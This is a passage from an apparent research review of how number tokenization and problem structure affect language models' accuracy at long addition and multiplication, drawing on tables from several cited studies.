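Llama's low score with left grouping must also have other causes. If half of the problems were additions and all numbers were random, about 41% of the answers would be longer or shorter than the operands. A model that got all of those wrong and the rest right would still score 59%. Llama scored 36.5%, so it must also have failed on many problems where the token boundaries of the operands and the answer lined up under left grouping.

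### Separating every digit

Accuracy fell at all three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct when Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each operand, as in 3|4|7, and explained the notation in the prompt. The answer kept its normal format. The bars come close to giving every digit its own token, which we might expect to improve accuracy if the boundaries between three-digit tokens cause errors.

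The 192 problems with bars were different from the 384 standard ones. Random variation can't easily explain drops of 11 to 30 points, but the mix of problems might explain some of them. Half of the standard problems followed set carry patterns, and some of those patterns were very easy for these models.

We can estimate how much this could matter. Each of the four patterns makes up an eighth of the standard set. Accuracy on the hardest pattern, the carry distractors, was at most 73.8%. If the models got everything right on the other three patterns, the patterned half would contribute 46.7 points to the overall score, and the random half would have to supply the rest. The last column gives the accuracy on random problems that this implies:

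| Training stage | Standard format | Bars between digits | Lowest plausible accuracy on the standard random problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 81.6% | 62.5% | about 70% |
| Middle | 78.7% | 67.5% | about 64% |
| Finished | 85.9% | 56.3% | about 78% |

The estimates are rough because Dalton excluded unfinished answers, which changes the weight of each group. They suggest that the mix of problems could account for the whole drop at the middle stage, but not at the other two. For the finished model, a drop of at least 20 points remains.

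The unfamiliar format is a likely reason for the rest. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of their performance on 20 general benchmarks three models kept when every character of the prompt was a separate token. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 79.4%, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the generation before Dalton's model, kept only 62.0%. Because the tests split words as well as numbers, the results don't apply directly to arithmetic, but they suggest that Olmo models are unusually sensitive to text split in unfamiliar ways.

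Dalton's test also provides little evidence about left and right grouping, because the bars separate the operands' digits without regrouping them in threes. Since the answer format was unchanged, a model with multi-digit tokens would still have to combine several digits into one answer token. The result is good evidence that splitting numbers into smaller pieces doesn't automatically help a model trained on larger ones. To find out whether it is better to use single digits from the start, researchers have to train the same model once with single-digit tokens and once with multi-digit tokens.

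### Training the same network with different number tokens

Singh and Strouse described the ideal experiment as training one architecture on one dataset with several ways of splitting numbers. They also noted that this comparison is hard to make fair. Three-digit tokens represent numbers in fewer tokens, so a model using them would be trained on more arithmetic for the same number of training tokens. If both models are trained on the same problems instead, the one with single-digit tokens gets more tokens and more forward passes.

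In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer networks only on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed. They trained every network for the same 200,000 steps on batches of 256 sums, and repeated this from ten random starting points with various training settings.

The number of digits per token could differ between the operands and the answer. One network, for example, read each operand as a single token but wrote the answer one digit at a time. These are the average scores of the five best networks of each kind on 500 new sums:

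| Operands | Answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer accounts for most of the difference. They argue that a network that writes 578 as one token has to choose among a thousand options and, in training, gets feedback only on whether the whole token is right. If it answers 579, it gets no credit for the first two digits. A network that writes the digits separately gets feedback on each one.

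The scores in the table don't support that conclusion very well. Writing the answer as a whole number instead of digits lowers accuracy by 1.1 points when the operands are digits and by 13.3 points when they are whole numbers. Reading the operands as whole numbers instead of digits lowers accuracy by 1.4 points when the answer is written in digits and by 13.6 points when it is a whole number. The two changes have almost the same effect, and accuracy is clearly lower only when the operands and the answer are both whole numbers.

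But picking the five best networks hides how often training failed. Across all ten starting points, the networks that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably. Those that wrote whole numbers did not, however they read the operands, though some eventually did very well. The form of the answer also affected how the networks worked internally. Just before a network began its answer, a probe could recover all three answer digits if the network was about to write them as one token, but only the first if it was about to write them separately.

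For a broader comparison, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained small GPT-2-style models on ordinary text together with arithmetic and number comparison, generating 30 million problems for each task. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and could be fractional or negative. Single-digit tokens consistently gave better results than three-digit ones, but splitting numbers into single digits produced the most tokens.

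Kreitner and colleagues also tested three ways of turning an entire number into one token. The best one, BitTokens, represents the number as 64 binary digits in the format computers normally use for decimals. Small models with BitTokens were almost perfect at comparing numbers and at single additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. They did better than the models with single-digit tokens, despite producing the whole result in one forward pass.

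This fits the explanation that Baeumel and colleagues give, though producing a whole number at once may be manageable if the model gets feedback on each part of it during training. A BitTokens model predicts each of the 64 binary digits separately and gets feedback on each one, while a model that predicts an ordinary three-digit token gets no feedback on the individual digits. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible connection.

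Extra forward passes can still help. In calculating the mean of several numbers, which takes more than one operation, single-digit and three-digit tokens both beat the methods that put each number in one token. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to refine its answer as it writes.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that a controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues in 2024 also found single-digit tokens consistently better for arithmetic. The three comparisons agree on token size, but none settles whether digits should be grouped from the left or the right. Baeumel and colleagues, for example, used operands that were either split into single digits or kept as one token, so they had no three-digit groups to shift. The evidence for grouping from the right comes from changing how the input is split into tokens after a model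 has been trained.

The advantage of single digits can also disappear in short sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives these scores for simple additions:

| Model | Number tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Up to three digits | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | Up to three digits | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Several digits | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single digits | 98.5% |

These models differ in much more than their tokens, so the small gaps between them are not evidence that larger tokens are better. Their results do show that large models can learn to add multi-digit tokens reliably. Baeumel and colleagues trained networks with far less capacity, so their results may exaggerate how much accuracy a large model loses.

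### Which models use which tokens

Older models often had no consistent scheme. Their tokenizers used byte pair encoding, a method that builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together. Applied to numbers without special rules, it gives some three-digit numbers a token and not others. In GPT-3, for instance, two four-digit numbers could split in different places. Developers have since added rules for numbers, but they have not settled on the same one:

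| Number tokens | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, from byte pair encoding | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo | Singh and Strouse (2024) |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | Singh and Strouse (2024) |
| Single digits | Qwen 2, Gemma 2 | Baeumel and colleagues (2026) |
| Up to three digits, grouped from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Singh and Strouse (2024) |
| Up to three digits, grouped from the left | Llama 3.1 | Zheng and colleagues (2025) |
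| Up to three digits | gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* (2026) |

A vocabulary with a token for every number up to 999 allows grouping from either the left or the right. The direction depends on a rule that splits the text before the tokenizer looks up the pieces. In Llama 3.1, this rule works from the left. Singh and Strouse suggest that OpenAI chose three-digit tokens to fit more numerical data into each training run. Larger tokens also give a model fewer token boundaries to carry across.

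The table is not a reliable guide to the scheme of a newer model. Llama changed from single digits to groups of three between its second and third generations, and Claude 2.1 dates from 2023. Companies don't always disclose the tokenizers of their closed models. GPT-5's higher accuracy at digit counts divisible by three suggests that OpenAI still grouped digits in threes in 2025, but that is an inference from the model's errors.

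Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference. If such a paper finds that a Qwen model adds ten-digit numbers better than Llama 3.1, part of the gap could come from Llama grouping digits from the left. Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama's score on ten-digit addition and subtraction just by moving the token boundaries.

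## Misaligned operands and accuracy that rises every third length

GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three from the left, and it adds random numbers more accurately when their digit count is a multiple of three. Going from 29 digits to 30 therefore tends to make a sum easier for it, and going on to 31 makes it harder again. Its tokenizer splits a number of each length like this:

| Digits | Tokens | Token count |
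|---|---|---|
| 29 | 314 159 265 358 979 323 846 264 338 32 | 10 |
| 30 | 314 159 265 358 979 323 846 264 338 327 | 10 |
| 31 | 314 159 265 358 979 323 846 264 338 327 9 | 11 |

The token count can't explain the rise in accuracy, because it never falls as a number gets longer. Of the three numbers, only the 30-digit one consists entirely of full tokens. Its token boundaries also fall where commas would go, so its last three tokens count millions, thousands and ones. In the 29-digit number, the token 338 counts hundreds, and in the 31-digit number, the token 327 counts tens.

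The problem GPT-3.5 had with answers longer than the operands doesn't explain this by itself either. About 60% of random sums have such an answer, however long the operands are, so a model that failed only on those would do equally badly at 29, 30 and 31 digits.

Bie and colleagues connect GPT-5's cycle with misalignment errors, the main kind of mistake for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How to recognize a shifted sum

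To check a wrong answer to A + B for misalignment, Bie and colleagues compare it with 20 shifted sums. Each one moves one of the operands between one and ten places to the left by adding zeros to its end. If s is positive, A gets s zeros, and if s is negative, B gets them:

shifted sum = A × 10^max(0, s) + B × 10^max(0, −s)

An answer counts as a misalignment error if its first six digits match the start of any shifted sum. The rest doesn't have to match, because a model that starts wrong tends to make more mistakes. Answers that just repeat A or B don't count.

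Bie and colleagues illustrate the test with 555,555 + 123,456, where the correct answer is 679,011. These are some of its shifted sums:

| Shift s | Shifted sum | First six digits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 555,555 + 1,234,560 = 1,790,115 | 179011 |
| +1 | 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006 | 567900 |
| +3 | 555,555,000 + 123,456 = 555,678,456 | 555678 |
| +7 | 5,555,550,000,000 + 123,456 = 5,555,550,123,456 | 555555 |

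If a model answered 5,679,002, the test would identify a shift of +1, even though its last digit matches neither the correct sum nor the shifted one.

At most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings match, so a random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time. The seven systems gave 70,000 answers. Even if all of them had been random wrong answers, only one or two would have passed, but 8,624 did.

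False matches are more likely to come from copying than from chance. When the shift is seven places or more, the first six digits of the shifted sum are nearly always the first six digits of one operand, as in the last row of the table. A model that began by copying A and then wrote nonsense would pass the test. Matches at shifts of one or three places are more convincing, because some of the six digits must match the result of adding the wrong columns.

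The test also misses misaligned answers with fewer than six digits, such as 1,725 for 147 + 255. This hardly matters for operands of up to 100 digits.

### Slipping by one token

For each misaligned answer, Bie and colleagues recorded the shift that gave the longest match. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B usually shifted an operand by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted it by three.

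In both groups the usual shift is one token. Gemini and Gemma appear to read one digit per token, and GPT-4o and Claude up to three. With three-digit tokens, the example's shift of +3 amounts to copying the first 555, adding the second 555 to 123, and finishing with 456. This pairs each token of A after the first with the token of B just before the correct one.

Except in GPT-5, the shifts were nearly always positive, as if the first operand were the longer one. Bie and colleagues suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first when adding. The models may also start copying the first operand before they begin to add.

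Misaligned answers are usually far from the correct one. Bie and colleagues measured this distance on sums of 40 to 80 digits using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the wrong answer into the correct one. For most models, the wrong answers formed two clusters, one close to the correct answer and one far from it. Those in the close cluster were often close-carry errors, and many in the far cluster were misalignment errors. This supports treating the two as separate kinds of failure, since edit distance doesn't depend on how either error is defined.

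### The cycle in other models

Noise is unlikely to explain why GPT-5's accuracy rises every third length. There are 33 multiples of three between 1 and 100, each tested with 100 sums, so the standard error of GPT-5's average accuracy at those lengths is below 0.9 percentage points. The difference between those lengths and the others is clearest for longer operands.

Bie and colleagues looked for the same cycle elsewhere by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each model's rate of misalignment errors at every length. The transform breaks a series of numbers into regular waves and measures the strength of each. A wave with a frequency of 1/3 repeats every three lengths.

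Suppose a model misaligned 10% of sums at lengths divisible by three and 20% at all others. The wave at 1/3 would then have a strength of (20 − 10)/3 = 3.3 percentage points. Sampling error would typically contribute only about 0.4 points, so a difference of that size would be easy to detect.

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all had a pronounced spike at 1/3, while the Gemini and Gemma models had none. Because Bie and colleagues scaled every model's results to the same overall size, the spikes show how regular the pattern is, but not how many errors it accounts for. Claude's spike could come from a fairly small number of mistakes.

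### Inferring the tokenizers

The comparison depends on knowing how each model splits numbers. OpenAI publishes its tokenizer, and Google publishes Gemma's. Bie and colleagues had to infer how Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 do it, mainly from online services that count the tokens in a text.

A d-digit number added d tokens to Gemini's count, so each digit is almost certainly one token. According to a technical report from Google, Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.

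Claude's token count rose by d/3, rounded up, for a number with d digits, as we would expect with three-digit tokens. But we can't tell from the count whether the short token comes first or last, because 1000 takes two tokens whether the tokenizer splits it as 100 | 0 or 1 | 000.

Max Buckley, a software engineer at Google, tested whether Claude groups digits from the left or the right. In *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), he describes asking Claude to copy "1000" while limiting the length of its reply. The first token was an extra one that produced no visible text. With a limit of two tokens, Claude returned "1", and with three it returned "1000". Grouping from the left would have produced "100" before the final zero, so Buckley concluded that Claude 3 and later models group digits from the right.

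He wrote this about a year before Claude Opus 4.1 came out, and Anthropic may have changed its tokenizer in that time. If it didn't, the short token in a 31-digit number comes last in GPT-5 but first in Claude. Left grouping then couldn't explain the cycle in both models, though a short token somewhere in the number still could.

### Does the tokenizer cause the errors?

Bie and colleagues suggest that tokens with varying numbers of digits may make misalignment worse. The best evidence for this is that accuracy rises at every third length, a cycle that three-digit tokens would produce and few other explanations predict. The custom of writing long numbers in groups of three is a less likely cause, because Gemini and Gemma presumably learned from similar text and show no cycle.

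The comparison between models is weaker because all the models with single-digit tokens come from Google, and all those with three-digit tokens come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Any difference in how the companies train their models could affect how often the models misalign numbers.

Results from Yan and colleagues help a little, because they include Qwen2.5-7B, a single-digit model from another company. If it had a cycle of three, its accuracy at 6, 9, 12 and 15 digits should be above the average of the lengths on either side. The differences, in percentage points, are:

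| Digits | Plain sums | Sums in everyday language |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 9 | −2.3 | +2.2 |
| 12 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −2.3 |

There is no sign of a cycle, which is what we would expect with single-digit tokens. But these sums are short, and a weak cycle could be lost in the noise. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy recovers at 8 to 10 digits for many models, but this isn't a three-digit cycle, because the dip before it includes six digits, a multiple of three.

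Three-digit tokens might reduce misalignment overall, even if they cause the cycle. Bie and colleagues note that the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign operands more often. Short tokens might cancel only part of the benefit of longer ones. For example, a model might misalign 20% of sums with single-digit tokens, 5% with only full three-digit tokens, and 12% when one token is short. Switching it to single digits would remove the cycle but lower its accuracy at every length.

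Models with single-digit tokens may misalign operands more often because matching digits are farther apart. In a sum of two 60-digit numbers, each digit of the second operand comes about 61 tokens after its partner in the first. With three-digit tokens, the distance is about 21. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes failures on long operands to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position, because standard versions work poorly at distances that didn't appear in training.

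A model that misjudged such a distance by one token would shift an operand by one place if its tokens held one digit each, or by three places if they held three, which matches the usual shifts. This error wouldn't explain why accuracy rises every third length, because the distance in tokens is the same for 28, 29 and 30 digits. The survey's evidence also comes largely from models trained on short sums and tested on longer ones, so it applies less directly to Gemini.

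GPT-5's cycle might also come from how it writes numbers. If it uses commas in its answer or in hidden working, the numbers it writes are grouped from the right. The operands it reads are grouped the same way only when their length is a multiple of three. At 29 or 31 digits, it would have to regroup every token, which gives it more chances to lose its place. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by comparing replies with and without commas. It wouldn't explain Claude's cycle if Claude already groups numbers from the right.

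### Looking for a replication

As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a test for the cycle. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* comes closest. It reports addition accuracy by length for Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and the two Gemini 2.5 models, usually from 100 sums per length. It compares several formulas for the decline, but all are smooth curves, so any regular rise and fall would look like scatter around the line. The raw records are public, so if the tested lengths are close enough together, someone could check whether Claude's scatter repeats every three digits.

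The same study found that accuracy always fell more sharply than it would if every step had the same independent risk of error. This was true of both addition and a task in which the model replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. The letter task has no second operand to misalign, so misalignment can't fully explain the sharp drop, although a model can also lose its place in a single string.

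Buckley's tests of GPT-4o are the nearest thing to an experiment on one of the models with a cycle. He gave it 300 sums with and without commas in each of two ranges:

| Operands | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 to 10^9 − 1 | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| 10^17 to 10^20 − 1 | 89.7% | 96.3% |

If he drew the numbers uniformly, about 81% of the pairs in the first range had nine digits each, and about 81% in the second had twenty. Commas change how the digits are grouped in a twenty-digit operand but not in a nine-digit one. If short tokens at the end of the operands were the problem, commas would therefore help mainly in the second range. The gains were 4.3 points in the first range and 6.6 in the second. That difference of 2.3 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6, so we can't tell from these results whether short tokens were the problem.

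### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use the same sums throughout and change only the token boundaries. The leading digits should add up to at most 8, so that the answer is never longer than the operands. For a model that groups from the left, a 29-digit operand could take three forms:

| Format | Tokens, without the separators | Short token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 314 159 … 338 32 | Last |
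| Commas | 31 415 … 433 832 | First |
| One leading zero | 031 415 … 433 832 | None |

Worked examples in the prompt would show the model how to write its answer in the same format. The 31-digit operands would need two leading zeros. Adding commas to the 30-digit operands in one version and three leading zeros in another would show how much the unusual format itself helps or hurts.

If a short token at the end causes the errors, commas and zeros should both raise accuracy at 29 and 31 digits to about the level at 30. If a short token anywhere causes them, only the zeros should. If the gap remains in both formats, token boundaries probably aren't the cause. With 1,000 sums per format and length, and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies would be about 1.8 percentage points.

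In Mohsenvand's tests, the best 2026 models made no mistakes below 300 digits when they could write out their working, so testing them would require longer numbers or a ban on working. OpenAI's open-weight models would make a cleaner test because, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, they have a token for every number of up to three digits. Researchers could therefore feed them either grouping directly, without adding commas.

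Arcee's Trinity Large groups digits from the right, as in 1 | 234 | 567, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. If only a short token at the end hurts accuracy, Trinity Large's accuracy should not rise and fall in a three-digit cycle as numbers get longer.

None of these tests would show whether three-digit tokens cause less misalignment than single digits, because a trained model has adapted to its own tokens. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks on each scheme to find out. Baeumel and colleagues have built networks that tokenize the operands one way and the answer another, but only for three-digit numbers. Extending their design to operands of perhaps 4 to 30 digits would show how often each scheme leads to misalignment and whether the cycle comes from the input tokens or the output tokens.

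## Partial products and nonzero digits in multiplication

Digit count measures the amount of column work in addition, which takes one column sum per digit, but it doesn't measure the equivalent work in multiplication. Multiplying 38 by 47 takes four digit products: 8 × 7 = 56, 3 × 7 = 21, 8 × 4 = 32 and 3 × 4 = 12. The factors in 3000 × 4000 are twice as long and have 16 digit products, but 15 of those are zero, which leaves only 3 × 4 = 12 and six zeros to write after it.

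Multiplying an n-digit number with s nonzero digits by an m-digit number with t nonzero digits involves n × m digit products, of which s × t are nonzero. A random five-digit number has 4.6 nonzero digits on average, because the first digit is never zero and each of the others is zero one time in ten. Two such numbers therefore have about 21 nonzero digit products out of 25. Researchers can learn little about the effect of zeros from random factors, so to study it they have to construct factors with many zeros.

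### Equal digits, unequal work

Even when no digit is zero, multiplications with the same total number of digits can require different numbers of single-digit products. With six digits in total, a one-digit by five-digit multiplication requires 5 of these products, a two-digit by four-digit one requires 8, and a three-digit by three-digit one requires 9.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), an early attempt to count steps instead of digits, represents long multiplication as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, with arrows from the results used to compute it. For 7 × 49, one of its examples, the nodes include the digit products 63 and 28. According to *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), *Faith and Fate* found that accuracy fell rapidly as problems became more complex.

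Qiu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 100 multiplications for every pairing of lengths from one to five digits. GPT-4 is now an old model, but few other tests cover the whole grid. This table averages the two orders of the factors, such as 2 × 4 and 4 × 2 digits:

| Digits in the factors | Total digits | Digit products | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 97% |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 5 | 97% |
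| 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 93% |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 8 | 78% |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 10 | 58.5% |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 12 | 27% |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 15 | 15% |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 20 | 0.5% |

Accuracy never rises as the number of digit products grows. Total digit count is a much worse predictor, since accuracy on problems with six digits in total ranges from 97% to 60%. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had earlier run almost the same test in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* and got nearly identical figures, including 77.5% for 2-digit by 4-digit problems and 59% for 3-digit by 3-digit problems.

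The number of digit products correctly ranks the problems by difficulty, but it doesn't explain how much accuracy drops between them. GPT-4 scored 78% on problems with eight digit products. If every product carried the same independent risk of error, it would have scored about 76% with nine, but it scored 60%. Its accuracy was almost the same with ten products as with nine, because the problems change from multiplying two 3-digit numbers to multiplying a 2-digit number by a 5-digit number, which leaves one fewer row to add.

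Gemma 4 E2B, a small 2026 model, shows the same gap. Bolton and colleagues report that it got 11.6% of 2 × 4-digit multiplications right but only 2.6% of 3 × 3-digit ones. With 1,000 and 3,000 problems, the difference is far too large to be noise. If errors in the digit products were independent, accuracy would have fallen only from 11.6% to about 9%. But with accuracy this low, the model may be close to guessing on many problems, so the comparison is better evidence about the few products it can manage than about multiplication in general.

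These results suggest that a test should record the length of each factor. In *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) build multiplication problems that vary the balance between the two lengths separately from the complexity of the carries.

### Arithmetic load

Balter and colleagues tried to combine length and zeros in one number. Their *arithmetic load* is the total number of digits times the total number of nonzero digits:

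C = (n + m)(s + t)

They chose it as a simple stand-in for the number of operations. The product of two numbers with a given sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so s times t is at most (s + t)²/4. Since s + t can't exceed n + m, this is in turn at most C/4. A quarter of the load is therefore an upper limit on the number of nonzero digit products, though the actual number can be much lower:

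| Problem | Total digits | Nonzero digits | Nonzero digit products | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 × 47 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3000 × 4000 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 30,000 × 40,000 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 7 × 34,862 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 36 |
| 347 × 628 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 36 |

C rates 38 × 47 and 3000 × 4000 as equally hard, and 30,000 × 40,000 as harder. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that C ignores carries and shortcuts and doesn't always rank problems by the number of operations they require.

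The last two rows show a less obvious weakness of C. For factors without zeros, s + t equals n + m, so C is the square of the total digit count. C is therefore the same for 1 × 5 digits and 3 × 3 digits, although GPT-4 scored 97% on the first and 60% on the second.

To test the measure, Balter and colleagues generated 10,000 multiplications from digit templates. V0V, for example, stands for a random digit, a zero and another random digit. They presented the same problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio, and also tried number words. For each model and format, they then fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

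1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁C)))

The curve crosses 50% at C = −β₀/β₁. With problems written in numerals, that happens at 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B. For factors without zeros, the fitted curves give these accuracies:

| Total digits | C | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 91% | over 99% | 97% |
| 7 | 49 | 64% | 96% | 92% |
| 8 | 64 | 18% | 68% | 72% |
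| 9 | 81 | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 8% |

Across the 26 combinations of model and format, R² ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 and was above 0.5 in 21. More detailed measures that counted carries did only slightly better. C is a useful summary of how hard these problems are, but the fits don't show that zeros make a product easier. C rises with total length as well as with nonzero digits, and almost any measure that increases with difficulty will have a high R² on a set of problems ranging from trivial to nearly impossible.

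The format of the problem mattered less than its load. GPT-4o reached its 50% point at a load of 53 for numerals and 52 for pictures of numerals. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Number words shown as images were harder for some models, lowering the 50% point from 69 to 61 for GPT-5.4 and from 70 to 51 for Grok 4.20.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to C = 100, so Balter and colleagues extended its test to C = 400. It began to fail near C = 360, on problems like 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970, which has 81 nonzero digit products. It also produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so the same C isn't equally difficult for a model that works at length before it answers and one that doesn't.

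### Column load

Multiplication adds digit products in columns, and some columns contain more products than others. If we number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, the product of digit i of one factor and digit j of the other belongs in column i + j. The *column load* is the number of digit products in a column. In a 2 × 4-digit multiplication, the loads are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and in a 3 × 3-digit one they are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The largest load equals the number of digits in the shorter factor, which is also the number of rows in the school method.

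*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models represent arithmetic, defines a column sum in multiplication as the sum of these digit products, without the incoming carry. This is the same as the raw column sum in addition. For 99 × 99:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column load | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw column sum | 0 | 81 | 162 | 81 |
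| Incoming carry | 9 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Full column sum | 9 | 98 | 170 | 81 |
| Digit written | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The largest carry is 17 here and 26 in 999 × 999, compared with 1 in a two-number sum. Two random digits have an average product of about 20, so a column with a load of five has an average raw sum of about 100 and carries about 10. Such a column almost always carries, and the model has to get the size of the carry right, so counting the columns that carry gives very little information about it.

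Qiu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the arrangement of digit products matters. They tested a small one-layer network on five-digit numbers times multipliers in which some digits were fixed at zero. In the formats below, d stands for any digit from 0 to 9. The columns give the accuracy of individual answer digits, in percent, for networks that wrote the leading digit first:

| Multiplier | Whole answer | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Ten-thousands | Hundred-thousands |
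|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000d | 85.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| d000d | 16.8 | 99.5 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 28.6 | 40.2 |
| 000dd | 5.2 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 45.2 |
| ddddd | 0 | 32.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

The formats d000d and 000dd both produce up to ten nonzero digit products. With d000d, only the ten-thousands column can contain two of these products, and accuracy drops there and in the next column, which receives its carry. With 000dd, four columns can each contain two products, and accuracy drops in all four.

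Without leading zeros, the harder format is a five-digit number times a two-digit one, such as 57,257 × 43, and the easier format is more like 57,257 × 40,003. Digit count ranks these two in the wrong order, and so does C, which is 49 for the first and 70 for the second. Both have the same number of nonzero digit products. Only column load ranks them correctly.

The network was tiny and got most of these products wrong, so the figures don't apply to large language models. But general weakness doesn't easily explain the pattern within each row, since the network did well wherever digit products didn't overlap.

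### Carries in small language models

Bolton and colleagues looked at carries in five small open models, using 16,991 multiplications with factors of one to four digits:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong tens digits that keep the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

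The problems were sorted by whether carries occurred in no columns, one or two, or more than two. Accuracy fell from each group to the next at every problem size compared except 3 × 4 digits, where too few problems had no carries.

Comparing problems with and without carries doesn't isolate the effect of carries, because problems without them are unusual in other ways. Of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, only 375 can be multiplied without a carry. Two thirds of those, 253, have at least one factor ending in zero, compared with 19% of all pairs. The rest contain mostly small digits. A model that was more accurate with zeros and small digits, and had no particular trouble with carries, would also do best on the no-carry group. One could control for zeros by comparing products such as 21 × 32, which has no carries, with products that carry and have the same number of zero digits, but the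 products that carry would still have larger digits.

Bolton and colleagues also tested whether the noise model of addition, in which errors cluster near whole-number carry potentials, applies to multiplication. They fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit factors and got a noise level of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74. A negative R² means the fitted curve predicts the errors worse than assuming the average error rate everywhere.

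They suggest that the pattern disappears because a product combines many intermediate results, any of which can be wrong. The noise model covers only errors in the carry. If a language model also gets the digit products or their sum wrong, errors will occur at every carry potential, including those far from a whole number.

The wrong digits support this explanation. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of those had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random guessing would give about 44%. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be the off-by-one mistakes that dominate addition.

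The two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of the effect, while Gemma and Llama showed none. Qwen and Gemma both read one digit per token, so single-digit tokens alone can't cause it. Llama reads up to three digits per token, but splitting its numbers into single digits with spaces didn't produce the effect either. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen represents numbers partly as repeating patterns, in which even and odd are easier to tell apart than the ten digits. They haven't yet tested this inside the models.

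In the highest columns of the answer, Qwen3.5-2B's errors looked more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% were. Only the largest problems have these columns, so these figures come from less data. No single kind of mistake seems to explain the errors across the whole product, even within one model.

### First, last and middle digits

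The units digit of a product should be the easiest to get right, because it depends only on the units digits of the two factors. For 592 × 392, it is the last digit of 2 × 2. The leading digit can depend on every digit of both factors. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, give the example of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319, whose square begins with a 9. Adding one to the number makes its square begin with a 1.

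They nevertheless found that Llama 2 and Mistral were much better at the first digit than the last. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how often it chose the correct digit. These are averages over ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers:

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
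| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 22% | 55% |

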